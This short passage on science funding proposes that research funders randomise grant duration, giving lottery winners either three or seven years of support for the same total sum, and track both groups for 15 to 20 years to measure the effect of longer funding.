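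Research funders could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. Some already use lotteries to choose among proposals of similar merit, which creates comparable funded and unfunded groups. A funder could also randomly give winners either three or seven years of support, while keeping the total amount of money the same. By following the three-year and seven-year groups for 15 or 20 years, it could measure the effect of longer support without guessing which ideas were stepping stones.
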